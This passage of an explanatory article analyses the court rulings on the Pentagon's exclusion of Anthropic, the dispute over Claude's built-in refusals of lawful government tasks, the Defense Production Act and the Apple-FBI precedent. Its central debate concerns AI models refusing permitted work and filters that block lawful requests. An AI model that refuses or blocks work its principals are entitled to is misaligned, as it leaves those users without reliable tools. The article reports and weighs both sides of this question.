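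Lin read this definition as covering covert acts and hacking. She found that Anthropic's conduct did not fit it, because the company had stated its restrictions openly and defended them in months of polite emails. She warned that, on the government's reading, a supplier could become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or insisting on a contract term.

The Pentagon's only written analysis was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, which warned of "hidden biases or backdoors". By the end of the case, the government had dropped the claim about access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It still worried that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version, but Lin found no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests would miss such a change.

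The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found that the distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism, and that punishing Anthropic for it was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years and in that time had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government had also argued that Anthropic might alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk.

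Lin also found the procedure defective. The Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. The law requires the secretary to decide that less intrusive measures aren't available, but the record contained only bare statements to that effect. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

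The ruling set aside the designation under section 3252 and the ban on contractors, but it did not give Anthropic a right to sell the Pentagon a restricted model. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. That case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply chain risk more broadly. Under the act, it is the risk that "any person" will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works.

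Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile, like the words around it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

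On this reading, the built-in restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users counted against Anthropic. The company had designed Claude to decline some tasks, and the majority read the statute's language on manipulating a product to deny its function as covering that.

The majority also relied on a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive's questions about the operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. In the California case, nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

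Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models helped the company much less in Washington than in California. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon can reject a version it dislikes, but it will fall behind if it keeps an old one forever.

The statute also requires a finding that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" because checking every contractor's possible uses of Claude would be slow, costly and uncertain. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless, since Anthropic later received the reasons and responded, but did not change Hegseth's mind.

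### The dissent, and what the reading means for other safeguards

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. At the hearing in May, she called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. In her dissent, she read "manipulate" in light of "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress was concerned with subversive acts carried out by deception. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

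Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older statute says "adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. Both choices support the majority's reading. But the majority's definitions are so broad that they seem to cover a program that locks out the eleventh user of a ten-user licence. Frazier made a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling while Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

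Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI has agreed to the main demand by accepting the any-lawful-use clause. But the majority's definition also covers what a supplier builds, and OpenAI says it runs filters it can change at its own discretion. If one of them blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could say OpenAI had designed its product to deny a function.

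Accepting the clause would still help OpenAI. The statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier but doesn't oblige him to. He must also find that exclusion is necessary, which is harder to show when the supplier is willing to discuss a setting. The safety stack may be secure enough while the Pentagon is content with it, but if the Pentagon becomes dissatisfied, the ruling gives it a powerful threat in negotiations.

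### Where the rulings conflict

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes, in effect: the statute targets covert sabotage | No |
| Anthropic's lack of access after deployment | Undercut the Pentagon's main reason | Beside the point, since training shapes each new version |
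| Cause of the exclusion | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Notice | Too late, and unconstitutional | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation and contractor ban set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The different statutes explain much of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, a question that doesn't depend on the definition.

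Katsas relied on the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term on 26 February.

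This is good evidence that general advocacy for AI safety was not the cause. It is weaker evidence that speech played no part, because Amodei's refusal on 26 February was also a public statement criticising the Pentagon's position. The timing fits both explanations. Michael's complaint about the press supports Lin's explanation, while Hegseth's demand for access for "every LAWFUL purpose" supports Katsas's. Henderson thought the statute already settled the case, so she did not decide between them.

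Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same panel or the full court. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also complained that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. Later that month, the former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta and others urged the full court to take the case, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported.

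The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal. Until a court rules otherwise, Anthropic has won the wider case but remains shut out of the Pentagon's systems.

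### The argument over a supplier's veto

The government can make its case without claiming that Anthropic is hostile. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that makes the laws on surveillance and war. A company that forbids a lawful operation adds a limit that nobody elected it to set and that voters can't remove. Its judgement may be good today, but its leaders may change, and another supplier could use the same power to block an operation that most of the country supports. If the law is out of date, Congress can amend it.

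The armed forces also need to be able to rely on their tools. Suppose an air defence unit uses a model to sort incoming missiles from decoys. One refusal in 10,000 could kill people, and the unit can't wait while a company considers an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank and the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government, argued that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on access creates an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

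Courts are also badly placed to manage this risk. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It thought a limited financial loss for one company mattered less than keeping judges out of decisions about how the Pentagon gets vital technology during a war.

Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that reliability was itself a reason for the limits. He told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposals came from how its models behave, including "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A manufacturer can warn that a helicopter isn't safe above a certain altitude without trying to command the air force. A model that never refuses doesn't make a unit safer if the unit relies on it for something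 it does badly.

This reply works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic did raise a reliability concern about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. But its main objection was that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with such information. It is fair for the government to say that elected officials should decide what to do about that, and for Anthropic to answer that a company doesn't have to sell its help in the meantime.

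Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. The offer largely addresses the fear of a sudden cutoff, and Lin cited it as a reason to doubt that Anthropic was trying to coerce the military. But the offer doesn't address refusals before the move is complete. The move took more than six months, and a refusal during that time could matter a great deal in a war.

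The government's argument is also stronger against filters that a supplier can change without notice than against a written restriction that Anthropic disclosed from the start, because the military could plan around a disclosed restriction.

### Forcing the supplier to help

In February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. A company that wilfully refuses can face criminal penalties. The Pentagon routinely uses the act to get military equipment and parts sooner.

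Regulations under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't sell the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms and that it had never sold Claude without them. The Pentagon could have answered that terms of sale are matters such as price and delivery, and that removing the usage policy from the contract wouldn't make Claude Gov a different product.

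That answer wouldn't work for a refusal that Anthropic trained into the model. To remove it, Anthropic would have to train a different model, so the Pentagon would be ordering a product the company doesn't already make. The act probably threatens a written restriction most and a trained refusal least. A classifier falls in between, because a supplier may be able to switch it off quickly but would have to change how the service runs.

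Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead of invoking the act, so no court had to decide any of this. Lin counted the threat to invoke it against the government, because it was hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a danger a few days later. Anthropic had already offered to help during the phase-out when President Trump made a separate threat on 27 February. He wrote that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against the company, with civil and criminal consequences, if it did not help.

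### Apple and the FBI

The best-known attempt to make a US company remove its own technical limit was the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple. After a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, investigators recovered the husband's work iPhone. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode, and the phone's security features prevented the FBI from guessing it.

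On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable those features on this phone. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court had upheld an order under the same act that required a phone company to help install a device for recording the numbers a customer dialled. That company already used such devices, but Apple would have had to create software it considered dangerous.

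Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never given courts this power, that other investigators would soon want the same software for other phones, and that forcing its engineers to write code violated the First Amendment. On 29 February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case. Neither his ruling nor the California order was binding on the other court.

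In March, just before a hearing in the California case, the government said somebody outside the FBI had shown it another way to unlock the phone. The government then unlocked the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether Apple had to comply.

A supplier that has trained a refusal into its model could use Apple's arguments, since it would also have to do new engineering work it objected to. Its position would be weaker if it only had to change a filter setting, which looks more like the phone company's task in 1977. The government may not need to win the argument, since the FBI found someone else to open the phone and the Pentagon found other companies to supply models.

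### Changing the law

Congress can change what a customer may demand and do. Congress often sets military policy through the annual defence authorisation bill. It was still working on the 2027 bill in early December 2026, so no provision in that bill yet bound the Pentagon or its suppliers.

If Congress banned a use, such as building profiles of Americans from purchased data, any supplier's any-lawful-use clause would stop permitting it as soon as the ban took effect, without new negotiation. OpenAI's filter would then help enforce a legal rule instead of substituting for one, and the Pentagon couldn't avoid the limit by moving the work to Grok.

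Congress could also require suppliers to permit every lawful use, as the Pentagon demands. That demand now rests on Hegseth's January memorandum, which a later secretary could withdraw. A statute would last longer, but unless it also covered refusals, a supplier could permit every lawful use in its contract and still sell a model with a safety stack that blocks some of them.
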